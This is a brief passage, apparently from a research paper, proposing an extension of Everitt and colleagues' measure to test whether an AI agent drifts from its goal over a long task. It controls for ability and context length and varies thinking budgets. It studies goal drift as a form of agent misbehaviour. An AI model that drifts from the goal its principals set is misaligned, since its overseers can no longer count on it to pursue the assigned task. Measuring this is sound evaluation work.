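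Everitt and colleagues' measure could be extended to test for drift. An experimenter would calculate the score at several points in a long task, retesting the agent's abilities each time with the same amount of text in its context. If the score fell while the abilities stayed the same, the agent would be drifting, not just struggling with a long context. Repeating the test with several thinking budgets, while keeping the number of actions fixed, would show whether deeper reasoning slows the decline.
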